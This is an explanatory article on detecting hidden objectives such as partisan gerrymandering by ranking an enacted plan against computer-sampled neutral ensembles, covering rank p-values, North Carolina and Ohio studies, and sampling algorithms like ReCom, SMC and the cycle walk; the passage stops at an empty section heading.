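# Detecting hidden objectives by comparing outputs with ensembles of neutral alternatives

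## What does it mean to compare a plan with neutral alternatives?

The ensemble method is a statistical technique for judging whether a plan that satisfies all of its maker's stated constraints also served a hidden objective. A plan is one complete output, such as a map that assigns every precinct in a state to a legislative district, or a schedule produced by an AI system. The stated constraints are the rules and goals the maker openly claims to follow, and a hidden objective is an aim that shaped the plan but is not among them. To look for one, an analyst has a computer generate thousands of alternative plans from the stated constraints alone. This collection is the neutral ensemble. If the original plan serves the suspected objective better than nearly every plan in the ensemble, it is an outlier, and the stated constraints alone are a poor explanation for it.

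Mathematicians and political scientists developed the method to detect gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party or group. *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) recounts how North Carolina, after a court struck down a congressional map with badly contorted districts, adopted a replacement with much better shapes and similar partisan properties. An inspector who checked only shapes would have seen a clear improvement. Checking a map rule by rule cannot expose a partisan aim, because a vast number of maps satisfy the rules, some of them heavily favour one party, and the mapmaker can pick one of those. The evidence has to come from how unusual the chosen map is among the maps that the rules allowed.

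The comparison takes five steps:

1. State the constraints, precisely enough for a computer to apply them. "Reasonably compact" has to become a number.
2. Sample many plans under those constraints. The algorithm that does this, the sampler, must have no access to anything that bears on the suspected objective. If the suspicion is party advantage, that rules out election results.
3. Choose a score: a number, computed for each plan, that measures how well the plan serves the suspected objective. For a map, it might be the seats that one party would win.
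4. Compute the score for the actual plan and for every sampled plan, and find the actual plan's place in the order.
5. Interpret the rank.

Most of the difficulty is in sampling the alternatives. DeFord and Duchin's *Random walks and the universe of districting plans* gives an example of a method that fails. An analyst starts with a favourite map, picks one census unit on the border between two districts, and flips a coin to decide which district gets it. Repeating this a hundred times produces a hundred randomly generated maps, but they are useless as a baseline because each differs from the favourite map by at most one unit. A useful ensemble has to represent the whole range of permitted plans, so the analyst must choose a target distribution, which sets how probable each permitted plan should be. The rules seldom determine this choice. For example, they may favour compact districts without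 specifying how much weight compactness should get.

The analyst also has to choose the score before seeing the result, because someone who tries fifty scores and reports the most extreme one will find something odd about almost any plan.

### The null hypothesis and the rank p-value

The null hypothesis is that the actual plan is itself a draw from the neutral distribution. Suppose that it is, and that the ensemble holds N sampled plans. Then the actual plan and the sampled ones are N + 1 draws from the same source, and the actual plan is equally likely to hold any of the N + 1 places in the order. Let b be the number of sampled plans with a score at least as extreme as the actual plan's. The probability that a neutral plan would rank as high as this one, or higher, is

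p = (b + 1) / (N + 1)

If b = 30 of N = 10,000 sampled plans are at least as extreme as the actual plan, then p = 31/10,001, or about 0.0031. A neutral draw would be at least that extreme roughly three times in a thousand. This is not the probability that the plan has no hidden objective, because that also depends on how common hidden objectives are, which can't be estimated from the ensemble.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why 1 is added to both the numerator and the denominator. The simple fraction b/N is a fair estimate of how much of the neutral distribution lies beyond the actual plan, but a test that treats it as exact raises too many false alarms. With 20 samples and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the paper's formula for the true rate gives 2/21, or 9.5%. With 10,000 samples the discrepancy almost vanishes, except when no sampled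 plan is as extreme as the actual one. The simple fraction is then zero, which would mean that a neutral process could never have produced the plan. The corrected formula gives 1/10,001, the smallest p-value that an ensemble of that size can support.

The formula holds when the samples are independent draws from the target distribution, or at least exchangeable with the actual plan, meaning that reordering all N + 1 plans would not change their joint probabilities. Map samplers often violate this condition. Many use a random walk, making a small change to one map to get the next, so neighbouring samples resemble each other and early ones resemble the starting map. Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, simulated a simple case in which every sample came from a short random walk that began at the observation under test. The false alarm rate could be far above the nominal rate.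 The excess disappeared once the walks were long enough that their results no longer depended on the starting point, a condition known as mixing.

The null hypothesis that a map was drawn at random is always false as a description of how people make maps, since neither legislatures nor scrupulous commissions draw them that way. DeFord and Duchin describe the argument as counterfactual, meaning that a process without partisan information rarely or never yields partisan results this extreme. This is informative only if honest human mapmakers, who also lack or ignore partisan information, draw maps that score like the computer's. Whether they do is an empirical question, which the North Carolina study below had a way to check.

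### Districts as pieces of a graph

Redistricting suits this treatment because it has a simple mathematical form. Each precinct, the local unit for running elections and reporting votes, is a node of a graph, and an edge joins two precincts that share a stretch of border. A plan assigns every node to a district so that each district is connected and all districts have nearly equal populations. *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (Herschlag, Mattingly and Zhou, 2026) starts with 8,941 precincts and merges some of them, chiefly to keep five cities whole. This leaves 6,975 nodes to divide into 15 connected districts of about 786,630 people each, with a tolerance of 2%. There are far too many possible divisions to list, so analysts take a sample.

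A mapmaker can weaken a party by packing and cracking its voters. Packing crowds them into a few districts that the party wins by needlessly large margins. Cracking spreads the party's remaining voters over many districts so that they fall short of a majority in each. For example, party A might have 260 supporters among 500 voters, who must be divided into five districts of 100. If the mapmaker puts 90 of those supporters in one district and divides the other 170 among the remaining four, at 42 or 43 apiece, party A wins one seat out of five with 52% of the votes.

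The same result can arise without anyone intending it. If party A's supporters live close together in a city, a compact district drawn around the city centre packs them automatically. In *Unintentional Gerrymandering*, Chen and Rodden (2013) argue that this happens to Democrats in many American states, where they are so concentrated in large cities and smaller industrial centres that they can expect fewer than half the seats when they win half the votes. In an earlier working paper, *Using Legislative Districting Simulations to Measure Electoral Bias in Legislatures* (2011), Chen and Rodden traced substantial bias in Florida to residential patterns alone.

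Proportional representation may be a good ideal, but it is therefore the wrong baseline for detecting a hidden objective. A map can miss it badly without any partisan design, or match it because someone engineered the districts to do so. The choice of baseline doesn't always change the conclusion. In Ohio's 2018 election for governor, Democrats took 47.92% of the two-party vote, which is proportional to 7.2 of the 15 congressional seats. When Herschlag and colleagues applied those votes to their neutral maps, Democrats typically won between five and eight seats, most often seven, and the average was below 7.2. The map that Ohio adopted in 2025 would have given them three, which is low by either baseline. In a state with more lopsided cities, the two baselines could lead to different conclusions about whether anything is wrong.

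### North Carolina and the judges' map

In 2012, Democratic candidates for the US House won over half the votes in North Carolina but only four of its thirteen seats. In *Quantifying Gerrymandering in North Carolina*, Herschlag, Kang and colleagues (2019) asked whether the state's geography could explain this result. They studied two maps the state had enacted, the one used in 2012 and its 2016 replacement, and a third that never took effect.

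For constraints they turned to House Bill 92, a proposal that passed the state House in 2015 but never became law. It called for districts of equal population, connected and reasonably compact, with few split counties and in compliance with the Voting Rights Act, the federal law that protects minority voters. It also barred mapmakers from using election results or party registration. The researchers turned each requirement into a penalty and added the penalties up:

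J = 4500 × population + 5 × compactness + 0.4 × counties + 800 × minority representation

The population penalty grows as districts depart from equal size. The compactness penalty adds up each district's squared perimeter divided by its area. A circle contributes 12.6, a square 16, and a district with long, thin extensions several hundred. The county penalty counts split counties and adds a large extra penalty for any county split three ways. The minority penalty applies when the two districts with the largest African-American shares fall below 44.48% and 36.20%, respectively. These are the shares in the 2016 map, which had satisfied the courts on this point.

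The weights differ greatly in size, but they can't be compared directly because the penalties are in different units. If every district is 1% off its ideal population, the population term adds about 160 to J, while the compactness term adds 1,040 if all thirteen districts are perfect squares. The researchers set the weights by raising them step by step until an adequate share of the sampled maps met each requirement.

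A map's probability was then proportional to e^(−J), so each extra point of penalty made a map about 2.7 times less likely. The sampler combined a random walk with cycles of heating and cooling. It favoured the same low-penalty maps as the formula but was not guaranteed to match its exact proportions. It produced more than 480,000 maps. The researchers discarded every map with a district more than 1.5% off the ideal population, a district whose compactness figure reached 80, a county in three or more districts, or African-American shares below 40% and 33.5% in the two relevant districts. The remaining 66,544 maps, about 14% of the total, formed the ensemble.

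They then recounted the votes from real elections under each map, precinct by precinct, assuming that people vote for parties more than for individual candidates. The table shows how many maps in the ensemble would have elected each number of Democrats.

| Votes applied | 2 seats | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 US House | 0 | 0 | 182 | 5,689 | 22,258 | 27,445 | 10,322 | 648 |
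| 2016 US House | 7 | 709 | 19,973 | 36,055 | 9,429 | 370 | 1 | 0 |

With the 2012 votes, Democrats win four seats under the 2012 map. They win fewer under none of the ensemble maps and the same number under 182, so b = 182 and the rank p-value is 183/66,545, or about 0.0028, treating the maps as independent draws. With the 2016 votes, Democrats win three seats under the 2016 map, with b = 716 and p = 0.0108. Five seats was the most common result among the neutral maps in 2016, so geography explains some of the Democrats' weakness that year, but it does not readily explain a result of three seats.

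A seat count is a coarse score, and with a strict 1% cutoff it would narrowly have failed to flag the 2016 map. The vote shares inside the districts are more revealing. When the thirteen districts are ranked from least to most Democratic using the 2012 votes, the tenth district in the average neutral map is 56.4% Democratic and the eleventh is 58.7%. In the 2012 map the figures are 50.1% and 74.4%, and in the 2016 map they are 51.6% and 66.1%. The larger jump in the enacted maps reflects packing and cracking, with Democrats concentrated in three districts and several districts ranked below them having fewer Democrats than geography would predict. To summarize this in one score, the researchers measured the distance between a map's thirteen ranked vote shares and the ensemble's averages. Under both sets of House votes, no neutral map had a larger distance than either enacted map, so b = 0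 and p is about 0.000015, the lowest value possible with this ensemble.

One weakness of the 2012 result is that the map lies well outside the set that the researchers sampled. Only four of its thirteen districts met the compactness limit of 80, and the worst scored 434.65. The researchers repeated the analysis with no compactness limit and saw almost no change, but even those maps rarely contained a district above 140, so the ensemble still did not include shapes like those of 2012. The 2016 map allows a much fairer comparison because its worst district scored just over 80.

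The 2016 map is also an unusual test case because its objective was not hidden. The legislature's official criteria included a "Partisan Advantage" clause that aimed to fix in advance how many seats each party would win. Sampling under those criteria would have built the partisan result into the baseline, so the researchers used House Bill 92 instead. Knowing the partisan aim helps in evaluating the method, because the comparison detected the aim's effects even though its constraints left the aim out.

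The third map was a check on the opposite case, a plan drawn to be impartial. Ten retired judges, five Democrats and five Republicans, drew this congressional map as an exercise in the summer of 2016. They followed the criteria of House Bill 92 and consulted no political data, election results or incumbents' addresses. Under their map, Democrats win six seats with the 2012 votes and four with the 2016 votes, in each case the second most common result in the ensemble. The corresponding p-values are 0.42 and 0.31. Across a range of other elections, as the statewide Democratic vote rises from 44% to 52%, Democrats go from four seats to six under the judges' map but stay at three almost throughout under the enacted maps.

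The judges' map serves as a control because people drew it, as they did the enacted maps. Human mapmakers have habits that no sampler reproduces, such as following a river or keeping a familiar region together. If such habits alone pushed a map to the edge of the ensemble, the judges' map should have landed there too, but it landed near the middle. This makes it much harder to attribute the enacted maps' position to the difference between people and computers. The partisan aim is the likelier cause, though inferring a mapmaker's intent from an outlier takes further argument.

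A single map cannot establish how often the test would wrongly flag an honest plan. The judges' map was also not fully independent of the ensemble, because Herschlag and colleagues had observed the judges' project and drew on that experience when they set their population limit. A larger set of human-drawn maps later came from Ohio, where members of the public submitted 104 to the state's redistricting commission. Herschlag and colleagues report that the median submission was reasonably in line with the neutral ensembles, but some submissions were extreme gerrymanders, which makes the set a less clean control group than the judges' map.

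### Earlier simulated maps

People proposed drawing districts by computer in the 1960s, long before it was possible to produce thousands of maps. In 2000 Cirincione, Darling and O'Rourke used randomly generated maps to assess South Carolina's congressional districts of the 1990s. Herschlag and colleagues class this algorithm and Chen and Rodden's as constructive, meaning that each map starts afresh from a random seed and the program grows districts outward or joins small ones together until it has the right number. Chen and Rodden used such maps in 2013 to measure how much bias geography produces by itself, the baseline needed to test for gerrymandering. According to *Compactness statistics for spanning tree recombination* (2021), Jonathan Mattingly, a Duke University mathematician and co-author of the North Carolina study, then refined the approach into a statistical outlier test that used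 random walks to generate the maps. A constructive algorithm may produce many similar maps and miss whole families of equally valid ones, and the probability it gives to each map is unknown. A plan's rank among such maps is therefore hard to interpret, because the null hypothesis refers to an unspecified distribution.

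## How are neutral plans sampled?

For samplers developed after the constructive programs, the analyst first writes down a target distribution, then looks for an algorithm that draws from it.

A state has far too many permitted maps to list. Minnesota, for example, forms each Senate district by joining two neighbouring House districts. Even if the House districts stay fixed, there are 6,156,723,718,225,577,984 ways to pair them (DeFord, Duchin and Solomon, 2020, *Recombination*). If mapmakers can move the House lines too, a reasonable guess is 10^100. A state has thousands of precincts, but the largest districting problem that researchers can readily enumerate is a 7 by 7 grid divided into seven districts of seven cells, which has 158,753,814 solutions (Cannon, Duchin and colleagues, 2025, *Spanning Trees and Redistricting*).

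### Choosing a target distribution

"A random map" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the target distribution. For example, there are 117 ways to divide a 4 by 4 grid of equal cells into four connected districts of four cells each. The uniform distribution gives each of these plans a probability of 1/117.

The spanning tree distribution gives more weight to plans with compact districts. A spanning tree of a district is a set of links between neighbouring cells that connects all the cells without forming a loop. In a 2 by 2 square, four links form a ring, and removing any one leaves a spanning tree, so the square has 4 spanning trees. Every other four-cell shape, such as a strip, an L or a T, has no loop, so it has only 1. A plan's weight is the product of its districts' spanning tree counts. A plan made of four squares therefore has a weight of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256, compared with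 1 for a plan made of four strips.

| Square districts in the plan | Number of plans | Weight of each | Total probability, uniform | Total probability, spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 256 | 0.9% | 39.1% |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 12.0% | 34.3% |
| 1 | 24 | 4 | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| 0 | 78 | 1 | 66.7% | 11.9% |

If an analyst suspects that a mapmaker secretly favors square districts, the analyst might use the number of square districts as the score. The plan with four squares is an outlier under the uniform distribution, with a probability below 1%, but it is the most common plan under the spanning tree distribution. Both distributions are neutral in the sense that they use no information about voters.

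Larger grids widen the gap in probability between individual plans. On the 7 by 7 grid, Cannon and colleagues compare a compact plan whose districts have 15 spanning trees each with a plan whose districts have only 1 each. The spanning tree distribution makes the compact plan 15^7, or about 171 million, times as probable. The effect on a typical sample is much milder because sprawling plans are far more numerous. The number of cut edges, meaning links between cells in different districts, is one measure of total border length. On this grid it ranges from 28 to 42, with an average of 37.6 under the uniform distribution and 31.9 under the spanning tree distribution.

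The uniform distribution is a poor baseline for real maps. Winding, tangled districts outnumber compact ones so heavily that they would fill almost the entire sample. A strict limit on shape doesn't fix this, since nearly all the maps that pass will lie close to the limit. An efficient uniform sampler is also unlikely to exist for the relevant class of graphs. DeFord and colleagues cite a proof that such a sampler would imply RP = NP, which means fast randomized algorithms would exist for a huge class of problems that computer scientists generally believe have none.

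Researchers disagree about whether the spanning tree distribution is the right replacement. Cannon and colleagues want it to be the standard reference, partly because it favours compact districts without a parameter to tune, which leaves less room for gaming the result. *Generalized Sequential Monte Carlo Sampling for Redistricting Simulation* (O'Sullivan, Imai and McCartan, 2026) presents a sampler that can use the same distribution, but describes the distribution as a convenient default with "no normative significance". Redistricting laws call for compact districts but set no requirement for the number of spanning trees.

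This preference can be very strong. *The Marked Edge Walk* (McWhorter and DeFord, 2025) reports that in Texas, a map sampled from a close variant of this distribution was about 10^466 times as probable as the enacted congressional map. A ratio between two single maps exaggerates the effect on a whole sample, as the 7 by 7 grid shows, but enacted maps tend to have many more cut edges than sampled ones. *A Cycle Walk for Sampling Measures on Spanning Forests for Redistricting* (DeFord, Herschlag and Mattingly, 2025) also notes that spanning tree counts treat borders between city and countryside differently from a measure based on perimeter and area, which may matter in a country where party support follows the same divide.

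### Flip and the Metropolis–Hastings rule

Early random-walk samplers relied on Flip, which changes one precinct at a time:

1. Choose at random a precinct on a district border and a neighbouring district that it could join.
2. Reassign the precinct to that district.
3. Check that every district is still connected and that populations are still balanced. If not, undo the change and choose again.

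A long enough walk of this kind spends a stable share of its time at each map, and these shares make up its stationary distribution. For plain Flip, a map's share is proportional to the number of permitted moves available from it, so a map with 50 moves gets 25% more weight than a map with 40. Maps with longer borders have more permitted moves, so the walk spends more time at them, which is rarely what the analyst wants.

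The Metropolis–Hastings rule corrects this. It treats each move as a proposal and accepts it with probability

a = min(1, [π(new) × Q(new → old)] / [π(old) × Q(old → new)])

Here π is the target distribution, and Q is the probability of proposing a move from one map to the other. If the walk rejects the proposal, it stays at the current map and counts it again.

Suppose the target is uniform, so that the two π terms cancel. The walk proposes the move from the map with 40 options to the map with 50 with probability 1/40, and the reverse move with probability 1/50. The rule accepts the forward move with probability 40/50 = 0.8 and always accepts the reverse move. If the walk is equally likely to be at either map, the flow between them is the same in both directions, since 1/40 × 0.8 = 1/50 × 1 = 0.02. This equality is called detailed balance. When it holds for every pair of maps, the walk is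 reversible and the target is a stationary distribution.

The rule uses only the ratio π(new)/π(old), so the analyst never needs the total weight of all permitted maps, which would be impossible to calculate.

Flip with this correction can in principle sample from almost any target, provided its moves connect all the permitted maps, but it is extremely slow. In *Recombination*, DeFord and colleagues divided a 100 by 100 grid into ten districts and ran Flip for a million steps. The starting pattern was still plainly visible. Their experiments on Virginia suggested that samples would need to be much more than ten million steps apart.

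The North Carolina study used this kind of walk, with cycles of heating and cooling to try to get around the problem. Heating relaxes the constraints so that the walk can move further, and cooling tightens them again. DeFord and colleagues doubt that this works well for districts. The hot phase produces tangled maps that are hard to change, so the walk can finish cooling close to where it started.

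### ReCom: merge two districts and split them again

ReCom, short for recombination, redraws two whole districts in a single step:

1. Choose two neighbouring districts and merge them.
2. Draw a random spanning tree of the merged region. Wilson's algorithm, a standard method built on random walks, makes every spanning tree equally likely.
3. Find the links in the tree whose removal would leave two parts with acceptable populations. If there are none, draw another tree.
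4. Cut one of those links at random. The two parts are the new districts.

Each link in a tree is the only connection between the parts on either side, so cutting one link always produces two connected districts. Step 3 handles the population requirement. Flip can meet both requirements only by trial and error. On the 100 by 100 grid, the starting pattern was still visible after a million Flip steps but was gone after a hundred ReCom steps.

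The small grid shows why ReCom favours compact shapes, and also why its target is hard to pin down. Merge the top two districts of the four-square plan. The result is a 2 by 4 block with 56 spanning trees:

- 32 of them split into two squares;
- 4 split into two horizontal strips;
- 8 split into interlocking L shapes, 4 for each of the two possible arrangements;
- 12 have no link that separates the block into equal halves, so ReCom discards them.

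ReCom therefore returns the two squares with probability 32/44, or 73%. The 32 is 4 × 4 × 2, because each square has 4 spanning trees and either of 2 links across the border could join them. For the strips, the product is 1 × 1 × 4, because each strip has one spanning tree and 4 links cross the border. Squares are thus 8 times as likely as strips. Under the spanning tree distribution, they would be 16 times as likely, because that distribution depends on the number of trees inside the districts but not on the number of links across the border.

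This border factor is easy to account for when a plan has only two districts, but no one has found a formula for ReCom's stationary distribution with three or more. That distribution approximates the spanning tree distribution and varies slightly between versions of ReCom, which differ slightly in how they choose districts or trees.

Metropolis–Hastings can't easily correct this, because it needs the probability of every proposed move and of its reverse. An enormous number of trees could have produced a given pair of new districts, and when the rules allow some population imbalance, the number of acceptable cuts may also vary from tree to tree. Summing over all these possibilities to calculate the acceptance probability is infeasible.

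### Reversible ReCom and forest ReCom

Cannon and colleagues solve the problem by rejecting some of ReCom's proposals. Their reversible ReCom picks two district labels at random and keeps the current plan if the labels are identical or the districts don't touch. Otherwise it merges the districts and draws a single spanning tree. If the tree has b acceptable cuts, the algorithm chooses one of them with probability b/m, where m is a fixed upper bound on b. It then accepts the new pair of districts with probability 1 divided by the number of links across their shared border.

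This last step cancels the border factor. In the 2 by 4 block, the algorithm accepts half of the 32 trees that give squares and a quarter of the 4 that give strips. The ratio of squares to strips becomes 16 to 1, which matches the spanning tree distribution.

The general proof is short. Write T for a number of spanning trees, A and B for the old districts, and A′ and B′ for the new ones. With k districts in the plan, the probability of the move is

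P(old → new) = 2/(m k²) × T(A′) T(B′) / T(A ∪ B)

The old plan's weight is T(A) × T(B) multiplied by the counts for the districts that didn't change. Multiplying that weight by the probability of the move gives an expression containing T(A) T(B) T(A′) T(B′) / T(A ∪ B). Swapping the old and new districts leaves this expression the same, because both pairs cover the same merged region. Detailed balance therefore holds, and the spanning tree distribution is stationary.

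The drawback is that the algorithm rejects a very large number of proposals. In one run on Pennsylvania's 18 congressional districts, it made 1,000,482 proposals. The districts touched in 217,050 of these, and the tree had an acceptable cut in 66,949 of those. About 2,200 survived the step that uses m, which was set at 30, and 443 survived the border step. The developers make up some of the lost time by testing proposals in parallel.

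Detailed balance ensures that a walk already sampling from the target distribution will keep doing so. To converge from any starting map, the walk must also be able to reach every permitted map, and nobody has proved this for realistic state maps. It is false on some small grids, where no recombination step can change certain plans with districts of three to five cells. Cannon and colleagues know of no such failure on graphs that resemble real geography and have at least six units per district, and they checked the 7 by 7 grid by brute force. The risk looks small for states, whose districts contain hundreds or thousands of units, but it is still an assumption that the walk can reach every permitted map.

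Forest ReCom uses a different method to sample from a known target distribution. Its state is a plan together with one spanning tree for each district, called a spanning forest. Each move still merges two districts, draws a tree and cuts it, but the algorithm now has to compute only the probability of producing two particular new trees. The tree it drew must have consisted of those two trees joined by one of the links across their border, so the sum has one term per border link instead of one for each of a vast number of trees. That makes the Metropolis–Hastings rule usable, which allows a choice of target distributions.

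DeFord and colleagues, in their cycle walk paper, describe a family of these targets with a parameter γ between 0 and 1:

probability of a plan ∝ e^(−J) × T(plan)^(1−γ)

J is the energy, a sum of penalties like the one in the North Carolina study, and T(plan) is the product of the districts' spanning tree counts. When J is zero, γ = 0 gives the spanning tree distribution and γ = 1 gives the uniform distribution. On the 4 by 4 grid, the four-square plan is then 256 times as likely as the four-strip plan at γ = 0, 16 times as likely at γ = 0.5, and equally likely at γ = 1.

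In theory, forest ReCom can sample anywhere in this range, but its proposals always have the shapes produced by cutting a random spanning tree. When the target distribution puts most of its weight on plans with other shapes, the acceptance rule rejects most proposals and the walk barely moves.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) doesn't walk from one complete map to another. It builds thousands of maps side by side, and after each round it corrects for the bias in the way it builds them. McCartan and Imai introduced the redistricting version, which works as follows:

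1. Start with N blank copies of the state.
2. Split one district off each copy, using a random spanning tree to find a piece with the right population.
3. Give each partial map a weight. The weight is high if the target favours the map more than the splitting procedure does.
4. Resample: choose N parents for the next round at random, in proportion to their weights. Some partial maps get several descendants and others get none.
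5. Repeat until every map is complete.

Suppose the target distribution makes two partial maps equally probable, but the splitting procedure produces one of them three times as often. SMC gives each copy of that map a third of the weight it gives each copy of the other, so the excess copies don't bias the next round. The full formula also accounts for partial maps that have several possible parents.

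In the version by O'Sullivan and colleagues, the algorithm can split off regions of any size and divide them further in later rounds, so it can handle districts that elect different numbers of representatives, as in Ireland. They prove that the weighted collection of maps converges to the target distribution as the number of maps, N, grows without limit. The theorem doesn't establish whether 5,000 or 100,000 maps are enough for a particular state.

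Repeated resampling can leave the sample with little diversity. If a few partial maps in an early round have most of the descendants, their districts appear unchanged in most of the final maps, a problem called ancestor extinction. The ensemble then provides far less evidence than the same number of independently drawn maps would. Cannon and colleagues describe a case from a lawsuit over New York's 63 state Senate districts. A rebuttal expert recreated the SMC ensemble that the plaintiffs' expert had used and found that 31 of the 63 districts were identical in 3,129 of the 5,000 maps.

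Cannon and colleagues develop a competing method, but SMC's proponents also acknowledge the problem. The newer SMC algorithm can add steps to its rounds that merge two neighbouring regions and split them again, making plans descended from the same parent less alike. O'Sullivan and colleagues have used it on the 203 districts of the Pennsylvania House, which the original algorithm could not handle.

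SMC also depends on spanning tree counts, because its target distribution contains T(plan)^ρ, where ρ plays the same role as 1 − γ. As a rule of thumb, O'Sullivan and colleagues expect SMC to perform much worse when ρ is below 0.7 or above 1.3.

### The cycle walk and the marked edge walk

Two algorithms from 2025 reduce this dependence. The cycle walk, like forest ReCom, keeps a spanning tree for each district, but it edits the trees instead of replacing them. It alternates between two moves.

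The internal move changes a single district's tree without changing the district. It adds a link that isn't in the tree, which creates a loop, and then removes a random link from that loop. The external move picks two neighbouring districts and adds two links across their border, which creates a single loop through both trees. It then removes two links from the loop, chosen at random from the pairs that leave both populations within the limits. This leaves two trees, usually with a different border between them. The sampler uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule to accept or reject the result.

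The size of the change depends on the loop and on where the algorithm cuts it. A step may transfer a few precincts or a large part of a district. Small changes are useful when the target distribution differs from the spanning tree distribution, because a slightly changed version of an acceptable map is more likely to be acceptable than a map with two districts redrawn from scratch.

DeFord and colleagues tested this on North Carolina's 14 congressional districts with a population tolerance of 2%. They ran several independent walks for each value of γ and measured error by how much the districts' vote shares differed between walks. For forest ReCom, the error at γ = 0.3 was more than four times the error at γ = 0 after the same number of steps. The cycle walk's error was about the same at 0.3 as at 0, and about 50% higher at 0.5. Neither algorithm converged at γ = 1. At γ = 0, forest ReCom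 needed about half as many steps as the cycle walk for each effectively independent sample, although its steps take longer to compute.

Raising γ alone fills the sample with winding districts, because the tree counts lose influence. The researchers therefore added to J the kind of compactness penalty used in the 2019 study of North Carolina and increased its weight along with γ, which kept the sampled districts about as compact as before. With this penalty, the cycle walk converged about equally well up to γ = 0.6, while forest ReCom began to slow at 0.2. An analyst can thus replace much of the built-in preference for spanning trees with a definition of compactness that a legislature might use.

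The marked edge walk represents a plan with a single spanning tree of the state. For k districts, it marks k − 1 of the tree's links, and removing those links would leave one connected piece per district. At each step, the algorithm adds a link to the tree, removes an unmarked link from the resulting loop, and then moves one mark to an adjacent link. If the new pieces have unequal populations, it rejects the step. Otherwise it accepts or rejects the step by the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

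Many combinations of tree and marks describe the same plan, and compact plans have more of them. McWhorter and DeFord divide the target by the number of combinations, which completely removes the spanning tree preference from the target. They tested this on Cheshire County, New Hampshire, which has only 27 units and 34,225 balanced divisions into two districts. With a uniform target, the walk visited 99% of the divisions in a million steps and all of them in ten million. The divisions it took longest to find had long borders, which is evidence that the proposals still favor compact plans even when the target is uniform.

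The walk also worked on Texas, which has 8,933 precincts, but the target distribution there was not uniform. The target favoured maps with close to the enacted map's 3,346 cut edges and a nearly even partisan balance. The correction requires counting spanning trees at every step, which becomes slow on a graph of that size.

In the Texas experiment and a similar one in New Hampshire, the weight given to each map peaked at a chosen number of cut edges, but the samples centred on a different number. The probability of seeing a given number of cut edges is proportional to the weight of each such map multiplied by the number of such maps, and there are far more maps with longer borders, which cut more edges. An analyst who wants a certain typical compactness therefore has to check the sample and adjust the weights.

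In *Redistricting from the Bottom Up* (2026), McWhorter, Hammond and colleagues used the marked edge walk to sample Missouri maps that take account of residents' descriptions of their communities. They chose it because they needed an explicit target distribution, which ordinary ReCom doesn't provide.

No one has proved how quickly either algorithm converges. Such a proof does exist for the up-down walk, a simpler procedure that adds and removes links without regard to population, but most of the trees it produces are useless for redistricting. On the 4 by 4 grid, only 35,624 of the 100,352 spanning trees can be cut into four equal districts, and the rejection rate grows exponentially with the number of districts. *The Balanced Up-Down Walk* (Akitaya, Cannon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that visits only trees with a balanced cut. It proves that this version can reach every such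 tree in some cases where ReCom gets stuck, but the proof of fast convergence no longer applies.

### Turning constraints into code

A sampler can enforce a rule as a hard constraint, which every map must satisfy, or as a soft constraint, which makes violations less probable. A soft constraint adds to the energy J. A hard constraint makes the energy infinite, so the map's probability is e^(−∞) = 0 and the sampler always rejects it. The following sketch combines both with the Metropolis–Hastings rule:

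```
def energy(plan):
    if not all_districts_connected(plan):       # hard
        return INFINITY
    if largest_population_error(plan) > 0.02:   # hard
        return INFINITY
    return 3 * border_penalty(plan) + 2 * split_counties(plan)   # soft

def step(plan):
    new, forward, backward = propose(plan)
    ratio = exp(energy(plan) - energy(new)) * backward / forward
    return new if random() < ratio else plan
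```

The function `propose` returns a new map, the probability of proposing it, and the probability of proposing the reverse move. If the new map splits one more county and has the same border penalty, the energy rises by 2. When the two proposal probabilities are equal, the sampler accepts this map with probability e^(−2), or about 14%. The sampler always rejects maps with a disconnected district. The weights 3 and 2 are arbitrary in this sketch, but in a real audit they are substantive choices because they determine how much border length counts the same as one split county.

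Making every legal requirement a hard constraint can trap a random walk near its starting point, because the walk often has to pass through poor maps to get from one good map to another. One remedy is to use soft constraints during the walk, then discard the maps that violate the requirements. This leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining maps unchanged but wastes computation on the discarded ones, which were numerous in the North Carolina study.

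These techniques are unusually hard to apply in Ohio, because its constitution has detailed rules on splitting cities and counties. Herschlag and colleagues enforced some of these rules before sampling, by merging precincts within five cities. They enforced the county rules afterwards, by discarding maps that broke them. To produce fewer such maps, they gave links across county lines a weight below 1. A tree's weight is the product of its links' weights, so trees with many such links became less likely.

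Columbus needed a further adjustment because it has more residents than a single district can hold, and the state's rules require mapmakers to try to keep a significant portion of it together. The researchers gave links within the city a weight of 5, which made the trees less likely to cross in and out of it. The weights did not affect where the algorithm cut the trees, so the researchers also added an energy penalty for Columbus residents left outside the district with the largest share of the city. Both the weights and the penalty change the target distribution, so they are part of the ensemble's definition of neutral. A multiscale version of forest ReCom mixed poorly under these rules, and the researchers used the cycle walk instead.

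### The samplers side by side

In this table, "reachability" means that the sampler's moves can connect every pair of permitted maps.

| Sampler | Move | Target distribution | What is proved about convergence | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip with Metropolis–Hastings | Reassign one border precinct | Any, in principle | Converges given reachability; exponentially slow on some families of graphs | Can stay near its starting map for millions of steps |
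| ReCom | Merge two districts, draw a spanning tree, cut a balanced link | Close to the spanning tree distribution; no known formula for three or more districts | Reachability in special cases only; no bound on mixing time | Analyst cannot specify the target exactly |
| Reversible ReCom | ReCom with extra rejections | Spanning tree distribution | Target is stationary; convergence to it needs reachability; no bound on mixing time | Accepts about 1 proposal in 2,000 on state maps |
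| Forest ReCom | ReCom on districts that carry their own trees | Any, in principle; in practice, close to the spanning tree distribution | Same as reversible ReCom | Slows sharply as the target moves away from tree counts |
| SMC | Split many blank maps in rounds, reweight and resample | Tree counts raised to the power ρ, with an energy term | Converges as the number of maps grows without limit | Ancestor extinction; poor performance when ρ is far from 1 |
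| Cycle walk | Add links to form a loop through one or two trees, then cut it | Any, in principle; tested successfully with much weaker dependence on tree counts | Target is stationary; no bound on mixing time | Did not converge on North Carolina with a uniform target |
| Marked edge walk | Change one link of a statewide tree and shift one mark | Any, in principle, including targets with no tree preference | Target is stationary; no bound on mixing time | Counts spanning trees at every step, which is slow on large graphs |

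## Does the choice of sampler change the verdict?

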